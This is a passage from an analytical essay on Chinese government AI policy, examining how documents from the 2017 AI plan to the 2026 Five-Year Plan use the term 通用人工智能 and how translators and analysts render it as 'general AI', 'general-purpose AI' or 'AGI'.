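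Some of this language is a little less pointed in Chinese. The drafters write that the major developed countries are trying to gain 主导权 (dominance or control) in the new round of technological competition, while China aims for the "strategic initiative". Both full translations use "initiative" in both places, so an English reader misses that the drafters used the more aggressive word only for the developed countries. Governments often justify their own ambitions by describing rivals as more aggressive, and the difference in wording does not make China's ambitions smaller.

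Zhejiang, a rich coastal province, issued its own AI plan on 4 December 2017 to carry out the national one. The provincial government wanted to seize the commanding heights of development (抢占发展制高点) and exploit Zhejiang's first-mover advantage (先发优势), though the province was not racing the United States. Its officials were partly copying Beijing's vocabulary, but this shows how easily these phrases can be used for any development goal. Although the phrases are good evidence of a competitive outlook, they don't reliably show that the writer has a particular race in mind.

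### The gap and the aims at home

Few writers who quote the 2030 goal also quote the passage shortly before it, in which the plan admits that China's AI is behind that of developed countries. The plan says that China lacks major original results, has far too few top researchers, and urgently needs to work on laws, standards and infrastructure. It describes the gap in basic theory, core algorithms, key equipment and advanced chips as 较大, fairly large. DigiChina's translators merged this statement with the one about original results, so their version says that China lacks major original results in these areas and leaves out the "fairly large" gap. The Foundation for Law and International Affairs translates the phrase as "huge gaps", which is too strong. DigiChina's version would better suit someone who wanted China to sound confident, and the foundation's would better suit someone who wanted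 it to sound weak.

A government that admits weaknesses in chips and theory but still sets a 2030 goal may be serious about catching up. It may also be arguing for more research funding, as a science ministry would.

The plan gives far more space to China's domestic needs than to competition with developed countries. It presents AI as a way to help with an ageing population, pressure on the environment and the economy's need for a new source of growth. It calls for AI in schools, hospitals, old people's homes, courts, farming and traffic control, including robots that assist surgeons and software that keeps the elderly company. It also calls for AI courses in primary and secondary schools and retraining for workers who lose their jobs to machines. It describes AI as irreplaceable for keeping society stable and calls for using it to track shifts in what groups of people think and feel.

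### What the translators and other analysts made of it

The four people who translated the plan for DigiChina knew the text well but disagreed about what it was. In the commentary by Creemers and colleagues, Rogier Creemers called it "not a moonshot". The Moon landing had one clear objective, he argued, while the plan was a "Santa's list" of wishes with little on how to achieve them beyond spending money. He also thought it was an error to see the plan merely as "a Chinese ploy for world domination", since its drafters were mostly concerned with problems at home. Still, he noted that officials had spent real political capital on drafting it, and he expected considerable resources to follow.

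Triolo and Graham Webster paid more attention to who stood to gain from the plan. They thought the Ministry of Science and Technology had helped shape it, because the ministry was losing influence and could stay relevant by tying AI to nearly every other science programme. The plan also gave the ministry the office that would carry it out. Triolo and Webster expected private companies to make China a world leader in several AI applications by 2030, perhaps without much help from the plan. They doubted that one nation could lead in AI generally, since a firm with the best software for Chinese speech can't necessarily sell it in other languages.

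Kania took the ambition most seriously. She pointed to a detailed agenda and significant funding, and thought China might lead the world in AI, "potentially surpassing the United States in the process". Her reading is the closest of the three to OpenAI's, but she was forecasting what might happen, while Lehane makes a claim about what Beijing has decided. DigiChina's later retrospective, *AI Policy and China*, presented the three readings together and suggested that the plan's drafters might themselves call their dozen-year targets "educated guesses".

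According to MacroPolo, a think tank on the Chinese economy, the 2030 goal was a "high-profile signal to local government officials" that they would be rewarded for promoting AI. A detailed roadmap would have been impossible for a technology with so many uses. Mayors, university presidents and provincial transport chiefs responded by buying AI products, subsidising companies and changing local rules. On this account, the goal had to be simple and grand because its main readers were provincial officials who needed to know what Beijing now favoured, and it mattered little to them whether China ended up first or joint first.

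The events of the following months fit this quite well. Triolo and Goodrich describe a new office, led by the science ministry and including 15 other agencies, and an advisory committee of 27, mostly academics. One member was Gao Wen, who later wrote the 2025 article about great power competition. The industry ministry followed with a three-year plan, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) describes as adding detail to the State Council's document, including some concrete measures of progress. The education ministry's plan for training AI specialists, which CSET translated, came out in April 2018 and also ran to 2030. Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin, Chengdu and Wuhan issued their own plans.

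Triolo and Goodrich saw no major resources behind a new AI park that the city of Beijing announced in January 2018. They also recalled that earlier national campaigns for the "internet of things" in 2008 and big data in 2013 seemed to have faded. They thought the government was benefiting from a surge in private investment that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had started well before the plan.

### The goal since 2025

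Xinhua was still repeating the 2017 goal in April 2024. In August 2025 the State Council set new targets for 2030 in the AI+ Opinions. More than 70% of the economy and society should be using new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030, when the "intelligent economy" should be an important source of growth. A further step runs to 2035. The paragraph with these targets doesn't rank China in the world or compare it with another country, and CSET's English translation, *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), introduces the policy as one of accelerated adoption.

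When Lehane wrote in October 2025 of a Chinese goal to overtake the United States by 2030, the State Council's latest targets for 2030 were about two months old and concerned how many people and firms use AI. The 2017 goal may still stand, and a government could well think that using AI everywhere is the way to lead in it. But writers describing Beijing's goal for 2030 now have two official texts to quote, and the word "overtake" appears in neither the 2017 plan's three steps nor the 2025 targets.

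## Does 通用人工智能 mean artificial general intelligence?

The 2017 plan and the 15th Five-Year Plan both mention 通用人工智能. Translators disagree on whether to call it "AGI", "general-purpose AI" or, as one team did, "common AI". Their choice affects whether English readers think the Chinese government wants human-level machines or software with many uses.

### The parts of the term

人工智能 translates straightforwardly as "artificial intelligence". 通用 is an everyday adjective meaning "for general use" or "in common use". In the Chinese text of the 2017 plan, it also describes software, high-end chips, a computing architecture and the technical standards that military and civilian users are to share. Its usual opposite is 专用, "for a special use", which would fit an AI system that only reads X-rays. Taken word by word, 通用人工智能 means AI that isn't confined to one job, whatever its level of ability.

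The English term instead puts "general" directly before "intelligence". Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) argued in *China's Advanced AI Research*, a study for CSET, that "general intelligence" is an idea from the measurement of human minds, so the English phrase makes humans the standard and brings in emotion, consciousness and morality. Putting "general" before "artificial intelligence", as the Chinese term does, leaves only the idea of a broader kind of AI. They thought China had solved the problem "possibly without thinking about it".

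William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang later told a more mundane story about the word order, in an interview with Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who spent years in China, popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s. His colleague Pei Wang proposed 通用人工智能 for the same concept. Goertzel acknowledged afterwards that he preferred Wang's word order, but he kept "AGI" because he feared that people would misread the initials GAI. (They certainly would now, when many people would take GAI to mean generative AI.)

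If the story is right, the English word order is partly due to an acronym, and the Chinese term began as a name for what English speakers call AGI. That is a reason not to read much philosophy into the adjective's position. But the term's origin doesn't settle what it means today, because 通用 and 人工智能 are ordinary words, and an official who has never heard of Wang will understand the phrase from its parts.

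Chinese also has a term that follows the English word order, 人工通用智能. Hannas and colleagues found it far less common in 2022 and hoped that it would not take root.

### Two answers from CSET

In January 2025 CSET published *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Yuan, 2025), a translated interview with Zhu Songchun, a computer vision expert who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In a note, the translator explains that 通用人工智能 can be translated as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general purpose artificial intelligence". The translator chose the latter because Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable form of AI, not one that "resembles human cognition, as AGI implies".

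When Kuo asked Hannas and Chang about myths and misinformation on China's AGI efforts, they started with the Chinese term and gave the opposite answer. Their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They concluded, "Both sides are talking the same endgame."

The translator's note cites a 2022 study in which Hannas and Chang examined hundreds of documents and concluded that the Chinese term covers AI that may be less capable than humans, comparable to them, or better in some or all domains. In January 2025, however, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) defined "general artificial intelligence" as AI that replicates or exceeds most human cognitive skills, called it China's "state-sponsored goal", and put 通用人工智能 in brackets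 after the English term. The definition appears in their own English text, but a reader who sees the Chinese characters beside it could easily suppose that the Chinese state had adopted it. That same month, the centre also published a document whose translator avoided "AGI" altogether.

The two answers are less opposed than they look. The translator objects that "AGI" suggests a likeness to human thinking, but the race claim is about AI that can do what people can do, by whatever means. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player without thinking like one. In the 2025 CSET paper, Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, talks of reaching human-level AI and adds that general AI built on large models need not work the way the brain does. So even if the translator is right about Chinese usage, it doesn't follow that Chinese writers are aiming for something weaker than AGI.

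Interchangeable use is also weaker evidence than Hannas and Chang suggest. English definitions of AGI vary so much that an author who adds "AGI" in brackets after 通用人工智能 may still mean either broad ability or human-level ability. Scientists who publish for international readers also have good reason to add the English term, much more than State Council drafters do. Hannas and Chang's answer to Kuo didn't separate the two groups.

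The translator's choice also fits Zhu badly. In Yuan's article he insists that general AI must align with human logical thinking, and he presents a test for it inspired by the developmental tests that doctors give infants. Zhu, the interviewee, therefore wants AI that resembles human cognition, which is what Chinese writers usually don't mean by the term, according to the translator's note.

The English title also departs from the Chinese headline, 通用人工智能不仅是科技竞争，更是叙事权争夺, which means roughly that general AI is a matter of technological competition and, even more, a struggle to control the narrative. CSET's version begins "The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence", but no word in the Chinese corresponds to "race to". The translator used a milder term than "AGI" and added a race, presumably just to make the English read well.

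Other CSET publications mix the terms as well. The executive summary of CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* opens by claiming that the 2017 plan announced China's intent to create "broadly capable" AI, "also called" AGI, while the report's full title ends "on the Way to General Purpose AI". The one-page *Summary of "China's Cognitive AI Research"* says that China publicly claims to be building AGI, "long-regarded as AI's 'holy grail'". The researchers also checked Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 and found that most were on routine applications, but that a significant body of work was on technologies that might lead to AGI. This is useful evidence about scientists, but the claim about what the state announced has to rest on the wording of the plan.

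### The phrase in the 2017 plan

The relevant words are 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. Piece by piece, that is "data-driven", "general-use", "artificial intelligence", "mathematical", "models and theory".

DigiChina's translators translated the phrase into English in 2017, and two analysts have since translated it themselves. Johnson (2025) uses the phrase as early evidence of an AGI goal in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. Kyle Chan, the Brookings specialist who testified to Congress in 2026, uses it in an essay reproduced on the site Personal Learnings as evidence of how little Beijing has written about AGI.

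| Translator | English version |
|---|---|
| DigiChina | "data-driven common AI data models and theories" |
| Johnson | "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" |
| Chan | "data-driven AGI mathematical models and theories" |

DigiChina's version mistranslates 数学 ("mathematics"), which the translators seem to have misread as 数据 ("data"), a word that occurs a few characters earlier. It translates 通用 as "common", which is possible but hides the term from anyone who searches the English text for "general". That search would find the heading "key general technologies", but there the Chinese word is 共性 ("shared"). Lovely, who quoted this translation in his critique of the Commission, could hardly have spotted the term in it.

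Grammatically, 通用 ("general") can modify either 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") or the word for "models". The first reading gives "mathematical models of general AI". The second gives "general mathematical models of AI", meaning a common set of tools for the whole field.

Elsewhere the plan uses 群体智能通用计算范式, "common computing paradigms for swarm intelligence", and 人工智能技术通用标准, "common standards for AI technology". Both phrases put 通用 after the technology and directly before the noun phrase it modifies. If the drafters had meant common mathematical models, they could have written 人工智能通用数学模型 in the same way. They put 通用 in front of 人工智能 instead, so Johnson and Chan are probably right to read "general AI" as a unit. Two parallels don't prove this, though, because a long plan has many drafters with different habits.

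The phrase comes from a box of basic theories with eight numbered items. The first item, "big data intelligence theory", lists five research topics: methods that combine data with knowledge, computing centred on language and images, deep reasoning, decisions under incomplete information, and general AI. The character 等, "and so on", follows the last topic. The main text's passage on big data intelligence calls for progress in unsupervised learning, reasoning and language understanding, but does not mention general AI.

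The verb for the whole list is 研究, "to research", so the State Council committed itself to supporting theoretical work on general AI. Big data intelligence is among the theories assigned to the plan's flagship national science project, so public money could reach research on general AI. But a good mathematics paper could fulfil the item, which has no date, budget or assigned institution and does not describe what general AI would be able to do.

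CSET's statement that the plan announced an intent to create AGI is too strong. The plan supports the weaker claim that China wanted more broadly capable AI, since it also calls for machines that learn autonomously.

Johnson writes that the State Council "defines" new-generation AI to include these models, but the drafters are only listing topics there. He then joins the phrase to another from the section on machine learning, 强泛化能力, "strong generalization capabilities", and concludes that "generalizable" intelligence was a core research target. 泛化 is a technical term for how well a model handles data outside its training set. A system that can only recognise faces generalises well if it works on new faces. The English words "general" and "generalise" are related, but 通用 and 泛化 share no characters.

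Later in the same article, Johnson writes that Chinese AI policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of invoking 通用人工智能 by name, but his own quotation from the plan contains all six characters. He may mean that nobody had yet made it a named goal, which would be correct, but a reader who remembers only the later sentence will think the term is missing from the plan.

Chan accurately says that the plan mentions the topic "once in passing". He is the sceptic, yet he uses the stronger English term, "AGI", while Johnson, who thinks AGI is central to Beijing's strategy, uses the more cautious one. An analyst's choice of English is therefore a poor guide to his position. Chan's choice does help his argument, because he has to use the term "AGI" to point out how little attention it gets.

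### How to test a passage

The surrounding text often narrows the term's meaning, and the easiest clue is a contrasting term. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its officials to coordinate 通用大模型 and 行业专用大模型, large models for general use and large models for particular industries. Beside 专用, 通用 can only mean that a model serves many purposes. The 2023 *People's Daily* piece drew the same contrast with specialised AI. If an author contrasts 通用人工智能 with weak AI, or compares it with human beings, the more demanding meaning is likelier.

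Some authors translate the term themselves. In a survey of generative AI for a Chinese automation journal, Miao Qinghai and colleagues (2024) write "Artificial general intelligence, AGI" in brackets after 通用人工智能, so "AGI" is the right English for that article. The bracketed equivalent can also come from the Western writer, as when Johnson writes "AGI (通用人工智能)" about local initiatives that began in 2020. In their 2022 study, Hannas and colleagues report that Alibaba's research academy wanted its 2021 model to become the world's leading "AGI" model, but the Chinese they print is 通用性的人工智能, "AI with generality", which is vaguer and more modest.

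Authors sometimes show which meaning they intend by listing what general AI should be able to do or saying what doesn't count. Zhu told Yuan that it must complete an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and make decisions from its own values. Software that is merely versatile would fail at least the last two. Zhu, quoted in the 2025 CSET paper, also says that adding parameters to existing large models cannot achieve general AI, and he compares such models to climbing Everest when the goal is the moon. If he meant general-purpose AI, his complaint would make no sense, because large models would already qualify.

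Beijing's city government used the term in both senses in a single set of measures in May 2023. One phrase, 大模型等通用人工智能技术体系, refers to "large models and other" general AI technology systems, so it counts the large models of 2023 as general AI technology. Another item calls for exploring new paths to general AI through robots that learn from their surroundings and through brain-like computing, which implies that general AI had not yet been achieved. "General-purpose AI" would suit the first phrase and "AGI" might suit the second, so a translator who uses one English term throughout will misrepresent part of the document.

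Zhu's programme, which bears the name 通用人工智能, is plainly an attempt at something like a human mind, so translating the term as "general-purpose AI" would be misleading. His institute dates from 2020 and is backed by the city and two national ministries. According to an institute brochure, he set up general AI classes at Peking and Tsinghua universities in 2021, and the institute and Peking University founded a national key laboratory with 通用人工智能 in its name in 2023. In 2024 his team presented Tong Tong, a virtual little girl, as the world's first general intelligent agent. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* transcribes his account of her upbringing. She began in a small room with toys on a desk, then moved to an apartment with parents, grandparents and a younger brother, and now lives in a simulated town.

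Johnson reports that in December 2023 Inner Mongolia hosted a contest for "innovation applications" of 通用人工智能, which drew more than 120 companies. At the same time, the organisers launched a centre to bring general AI and industry together. The companies were competing to apply AI rather than to build artificial general intelligence, so "general-purpose AI" is the better translation here, although the Chinese term is the same for both.

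Geopolitechs adds that Chinese academics and executives often mean quite different things by AGI, and that companies may have no single definition of their own. Zhu complained in the same conversation that most people in companies who talk about AGI are entrepreneurs using the word to raise funds. His three characteristics are good evidence of what his institute wants, but not of what the State Council's drafters meant in 2017, three years before he returned from the United States.

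These clues give little help with the 2017 phrase, which has no opposite, gloss or list of abilities and appears in a programme of mathematical theory. The half-sentence in the Five-Year Plan is only a little clearer. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* quotes it as 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". As in the Beijing measures, "exploring" paths suggests something that the planners think they don't yet have. This slightly favours the more ambitious reading, though the wording doesn't show how ambitious. The person who started the thread wrote "AGI" in the headline, which readers will mostly remember, but "general artificial intelligence" in the translation below it.

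For passages like these, "general AI" is probably the best translation, with the Chinese printed beside it, because it is about as vague as the original. "AGI" is justified where the author adds that abbreviation or describes human-level abilities, and "general-purpose AI" where the contrast is with specialised systems.

### Terms that are easily confused with it

| Chinese | Usual English | What it implies |
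|---|---|---|
| 通用大模型 | General-purpose large model | A model with many uses; such models are already on the market |
| 通用人工智能 | General AI, general-purpose AI or AGI | Breadth, and sometimes human-level ability |
| 强人工智能 | Strong AI | Human-like general reasoning |
| 超级智能, 超人工智能 | Superintelligence | Ability well beyond that of humans |

通用大模型 is the term most likely to inflate a count of official references to AGI, because it shares 通用 with 通用人工智能 and translates naturally as "general large model". Johnson describes the industry ministry's meeting of June 2025 as a sign that AGI had entered the "operating system" of national industrial policy. But the phrase he quotes from the official summary is 通用大模型, which appears in an instruction to coordinate general and industry-specific models, products that companies were already selling to factories. Officials may well see such models as a step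 towards AGI, but the instruction contains no such statement.

强人工智能 sets a higher standard. An introductory article on China Telecom's cloud site defines it as AI that can do all the work humans do, and that thinks and solves problems as people do. The article puts "Artificial General Intelligence, AGI" in brackets after 强人工智能 and notes that people sometimes call it 通用人工智能. A company's explainer carries no official weight, but it shows that the two terms overlap in popular Chinese writing. Gao Wen used 强人工智能, the less ambiguous term, in his 2025 article. Although he ranks well below the State Council, this makes his article better evidence of an interest in human-level AI than a mention of 通用人工智能 alone.

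Chinese speakers who want to be precise can also use the English initials. Johnson quotes Alibaba's Eddie Wu as saying that AGI is a certainty (AGI已是确定性事件) and that the ultimate goal is ASI, artificial superintelligence. Because Wu used both abbreviations in English, they don't need translating, though his definition of AGI is his own.

Keyword searches for 超级智能 ("superintelligence") need particular care. The 2017 plan's list of platforms to build includes 大规模超级智能计算支撑环境, which DigiChina translates as "large-scale super intelligent computing support environments". Here 智能计算 ("intelligent computing") is a fixed expression for the computing that AI needs, and 超级 ("super") only adds that there should be a great deal of it. The item just before this one in the list is an AI supercomputing centre. A search program or a hurried reader could mistake the phrase for a reference to superintelligence.

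## What have Chinese authorities written about general AI since 2023?

The ambiguity of 通用人工智能 matters less where officials attach orders or money to the term, because the orders show what they had in mind. The main official texts since 2023 are these:

| Date | Text | Issued or approved by | Where the term appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Readout of a meeting on the economy | Politburo | One sentence |
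| May 2023 | Measures to promote general AI | Beijing's city government | In the title |
| 2023 | Call for research projects | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | As one topic among several |
| 2023 | Three-year action plan for general AI | Anhui province | In the title |
| August 2025 | AI+ Opinions | State Council | Nowhere |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | National People's Congress | Half a sentence |

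### One sentence from the Politburo

Xi Jinping chaired a Politburo meeting on the economy on 28 April 2023. The readout covers consumption, housing, local government debt, Covid controls and grain production. Its passage on industry includes one sentence on general AI: 要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险. This means that officials should take the development of general AI seriously, build an ecosystem for innovation, and take the prevention of risks seriously.

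In the sentence before it, on electric and other "new energy" vehicles, the leaders were more practical, asking for more charging points, more energy storage and better power grids. For general AI they named no agency, sum or date. But space in a Politburo readout is scarce, and *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a post by Heide for the research group GovAI, also describes this readout as the first to promote general AI.

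Lower-level officials had used the term before the meeting, and Irene and Westgarth's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*, published by ChinaTalk within weeks of it, collected examples. The state prosecutors' newspaper ran an opinion piece in 2019 on the criminal liability of "AGI robots". Beijing's city government began funding an "AGI Innovation Park" in 2021, and a district of Hangzhou praised a start-up founder in 2022 for dreaming of changing the world with AGI. The newsletter concluded that Chinese officials had apparently embraced the term "wholesale", but an opinion piece, a business park and some local publicity are weak evidence for that.

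The Politburo's sentence uses the same verb, 重视 ("take seriously" or "attach importance to"), for general AI and for risk. English versions mostly don't keep this repetition. Xinhua published the two official ones, *Chinese leadership analyzes economic situation, work* (2023) the day after the meeting and the fuller *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023) the following week.

| Version | On general AI | On risk |
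|---|---|---|
| Xinhua, 29 April | "attaching importance to artificial general intelligence" | "ward off risks" |
| Xinhua, 4 May | "Importance must be attached to the development of artificial general intelligence" | "remaining on high alert against risks" |
| Heide | "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence" | "importance should be attached to risk prevention" |
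| Irene and Westgarth | "Attention must be given to the development of general artificial intelligence" | "prioritizing risk prevention" |

Only Heide repeats the verb. In the ChinaTalk version, AI gets attention while risk gets priority, and in Xinhua's fuller text, officials are on "high alert". Readers of either version would think the Politburo was more worried about AI than the Chinese text shows. Anyone who cites the sentence as evidence that Xi cares about AI safety should allow for this.

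Both Xinhua versions use the term "artificial general intelligence", so an American who writes that the Politburo wants to develop AGI can quote China's state news agency and can't fairly be accused of a hostile mistranslation. But the Politburo did not define the term, and Xinhua's translators had no authority to define it.

Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, at one point refers to a "2023 Politburo study session on AI". The Politburo held its study sessions on AI in 2018 and 2025, according to the introduction to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The error works against Chan's own sceptical argument, because a whole session on AI would have been a much stronger signal than one sentence at a meeting on the economy.

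### How the newspapers explained it

The Economic Daily, a state newspaper that explains the Party's economic policy, soon defined general AI as an AI system with, in Heide's translation, "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". Heide writes that the newspaper quoted the Politburo's statement in defining the term, which could suggest that the leadership wrote the definition. The Politburo's readout doesn't contain one, so the four properties are the newspaper's own. They don't include any comparison with human ability. Autonomy and creativity require more than versatility, but an enthusiastic journalist could have attributed all four properties to ChatGPT in 2023.

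The People's Daily then published the opinion piece that ChinaTalk's Skeptic treats as the official clarification. Its headline, 重视通用人工智能发展, copies the Politburo's words exactly. The piece does contrast general AI with specialised AI, as the Skeptic says, but its next sentence describes general AI as "also called strong AI" and able to draw inferences from one case to others as a person does (通用人工智能又称强人工智能，能像人一样举一反三、触类旁通).

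The phrase 又称强人工智能 ("also called strong AI") supports the view that the article means AGI, because "strong AI" is the more demanding term. Chan quotes the passage in full, in both languages, but takes the article to mean "general AI" as opposed to specialised AI. The article's contrast with specialised AI supports his reading, but he doesn't discuss the words "strong AI".

The example in the article is more modest than the label. The system combines text, images and speech. When it meets a new task, it quickly "thinks of" (想到, in quotation marks in the original) related things it has done and uses what it knows to solve the problem creatively. The best chatbots of 2023 were starting to do something like this. The phrase 像人一样 ("like a person") describes how such a system reasons and doesn't imply that it could do most of what people do. The article's general AI therefore falls somewhere between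 general-purpose AI and AGI, and the article doesn't fully support either reading.

The Star's *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023) covers what seems to be the same commentary, which it dates to 26 June. The People's Daily expected benefits in office work, new medicines, remote sensing and weather forecasting, which are all uses for improved versions of existing software.

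Science officials were also excited about chatbots that summer. CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development* presents a speech by Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology who later led China's delegation to the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Wu suggested that ChatGPT would bring a "new industrial revolution". His speech carries more authority than an opinion piece, but it commits his ministry to very little because he gave it at a conference.

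### Beijing's 21 measures

Beijing's city government, which has the rank of a province, was the first to issue orders on general AI. According to China Justice Observer, it issued 北京市促进通用人工智能创新发展的若干措施, "Several measures of Beijing municipality to promote the innovation and development of general AI", on 23 May 2023, 25 days after the Politburo met. China Daily's *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023) reports that the city announced the measures publicly on 30 May, at the end of that year's Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference.

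Twenty-five days is a short time to draft 21 measures. In the preamble, the city presents them as a way to carry out its own plan to become an AI hub by 2025, and it had backed Zhu Songchun's general AI institute since 2020. City officials had therefore probably been working on general AI well before April, and the Politburo may even have picked up the term from people in the capital. That is a guess, but it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that every local document repeats what the leadership has said.

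Heide gives the fullest account of what the measures order, together with a companion plan for partnerships with industry:

- On computing power, the city would arrange a partnership between Alibaba's cloud company and the Beijing Supercomputing Cloud Center, subsidise the computing and give the city's large-model teams priority. It would also look for capacity in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. One of the documents describes the need as "urgent" (紧迫).
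- On data, nine founding members would form a partnership to supply developers with training material, and the city would build platforms for trading data and for crowdsourced labelling.
- On research, the city would support more efficient algorithms, basic theories of reasoning and of AI agents, and alternative approaches to general AI.
- On safety, independent non-profit bodies would develop tests for models, and regulators would assess any model able to influence public opinion on a large scale. The drafters also wanted work on 人类意图对齐, making AI do what humans intend.

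Nearly all of these measures would have helped a company building chatbots in 2023. Chan thinks that they hardly differ from ordinary AI policy and that "AI" and "AGI" seem almost interchangeable in them. The main exceptions are the interest in alignment and the research on other routes to general AI, which an official who wanted only more chatbots would have had little reason to request.

Beijing Municipal Government (2023) uses the more ambitious English term in its own translation, which aims at growth in "the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) sector in Beijing". Since nobody has built AGI, this "sector" must mean the companies that were making large models. Jin (2023), in *Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector*, uses the term similarly for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, attributing the new local policies to "the rapid development of artificial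 general intelligence". China Daily calls the same measures a policy on "general AI". Official and semi-official translators in China evidently use "AGI" loosely, which weakens the inference that Xinhua meant human-level AI when it used the term to translate the Politburo's sentence.

Beijing's published targets are in the hub plan, which covers AI as a whole. Jin reports that the city wanted its core AI industries to grow by 10% a year, to 300 billion yuan ($42.3 billion) by 2025. The measures on general AI offered support in the form of computing time and data.

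Heide saw the readout and the city's two documents as a "clear policy shift" towards the kind of AI that OpenAI and DeepMind were pursuing, which was a reasonable judgement in 2023. By July 2024, however, four city agencies, with the Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform listed first, had issued the *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+"* (2024), using a slogan the central government had launched that March. The earlier measures may have stayed in force, but the central government now favoured the newer label.

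### Other provinces and the ministries

Anhui, an inland province west of Shanghai, had a plan for general AI covering 2023 to 2025. Johnson describes a national contest held under the plan in the city of Wuhu. The provincial government ran it with the Chinese Computer Federation, and it drew more than 300 project teams. Winners could get financing and publicity, and some could get subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up in Anhui. Chinese provinces recruit car and battery companies in the same way. The subsidies were offered under the name of general AI, but they went to applications.

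On 31 May 2023, Shenzhen published an action plan for "high-quality" AI development and announced a group of AI funds worth 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion at the time), the largest sum from that spring. An article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu about several cities' plans mentions general AI in its opening lines but links Shenzhen's money to AI as a whole. It also relays experts' advice that local governments should avoid rushing in all at once and duplicating projects (避免一哄而上、重复建设). Counting only the spending in documents with 通用人工智能 (general AI) in the title would leave out Shenzhen's funds, but counting those funds as AGI spending would be a bigger mistake.

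In its 2023 call for projects, the industry ministry listed 通用人工智能 (general AI) beside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The ministry treated general AI as one promising future technology among several, including the metaverse, which had already begun to go out of fashion abroad. The small data centres described in the call also suggest an industrial programme of ordinary size.

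CCID, an institute under the same ministry, prepared slides on the general AI industry (通用人工智能产业) in April 2025 (CCID 2025). To show the industry's worldwide growth, it used a forecast that the market for large language models would grow from $1.59 billion to $84.01 billion. It also listed foreign programmes such as Stargate, the $500 billion American data centre project, as examples of government attention to large models. At least on that slide, CCID's researchers treated the general AI industry as the large-model industry. CCID does not set the ministry's policy, but it advises the officials who do.

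Shanghai used the term more ambitiously the same month. Johnson reports that the city's economy and information commission issued a notice on general AI projects that singled out embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other physical machines) and scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. Most of these fields go beyond ordinary chatbots. The commission, which ranks well below the city government, wanted several lines of research under one heading.

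### The AI+ Opinions

The Politburo usually reviews the economy every April. Two years after the first mention of general AI, the technology passage in Xinhua's Chinese summary of the 2025 meeting instead uses the phrase 加快实施“人工智能+”行动 ("speed up the AI+ initiative"). According to Chan, Xi did not mention AGI at that month's Politburo session on AI either.

In August the State Council (2025) addressed the AI+ Opinions to every provincial government and ministry. The document, no. 11 of that year, ranks above anything a ministry or city can issue and was the central government's fullest statement on AI since the 2017 plan. It does not contain the term 通用人工智能, and CSET's English translation contains neither "AGI" nor "general AI". Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* calls this the "one glaring omission" and adds that superintelligence is missing too. Chan also found no direct reference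 to AGI.

The State Council left room for research towards human-level AI, but did not set any capability as a goal. In a paragraph on models, it called for basic theory, "multi-path technology exploration" and new model architectures, and in another, on talent, it encouraged researchers to explore AI's "uncharted territories". A laboratory working towards human-level AI could apply for money under either heading, as could one trying to make cheaper chatbots.

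The State Council promises more fiscal and financial support, "patient capital" that can wait for returns, and government purchasing, but gives no amounts. It also orders a number of national bases where companies can try out AI applications. The National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, coordinates the work. In 2017 the science ministry led the office that carried out the AI plan, so the lead has moved from officials who fund research to officials who manage the economy.

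Trivium China's analysts attribute the priorities to Beijing's worry about an ageing population rather than about a race with other countries. China's population peaked at about 1.41 billion in 2021, and the share of people over 60 should rise from about 22% to 32.5% by 2035. With fewer workers, the government needs each one to produce more, and AI helps only if firms use it. The planning agency's explanatory note describes AI as a way to raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

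The analysts drew cautious conclusions from the omission. They took the directive "at face value", noted that state institutions were running projects on frontier models, and thought it highly likely that China was pursuing frontier research for the military. They also expected that an AGI policy might yet appear, since Chinese technology officials follow global fashions. After Mark Zuckerberg promoted the metaverse, Chinese governments issued metaverse policies within the year, mostly about industrial uses of virtual reality. If the pattern holds, a future Chinese policy with "AGI" in its title could be about factory software.

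Johnson sees the Opinions as AGI policy in substance and calls their targets "AGI-linked". The targets are adoption rates for smart devices and AI agents, which a country could meet with moderately capable products.

### The half-sentence in the Five-Year Plan

The term "general AI" returned to a top-level document in March 2026, when the Five-Year Plan included a clause on exploring paths for its development (探索通用人工智能发展路径). The verb 探索 ("explore") is weaker than the verbs used for the models, agents and robots listed before it, because it means trying without promising a result.

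Specialists in the DigiChina forum translated the clause differently. Paul Triolo wrote that the plan "even" supports exploring the development of "artificial general intelligence", and counted this among the signs of a more ambitious agenda. Johanna Costigan translated it as "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI". She argued that 通用 ("general-purpose") describes the tool's uses, while American definitions of AGI stress human-like intelligence, and that this clause is the closest the planners come to mentioning AGI.

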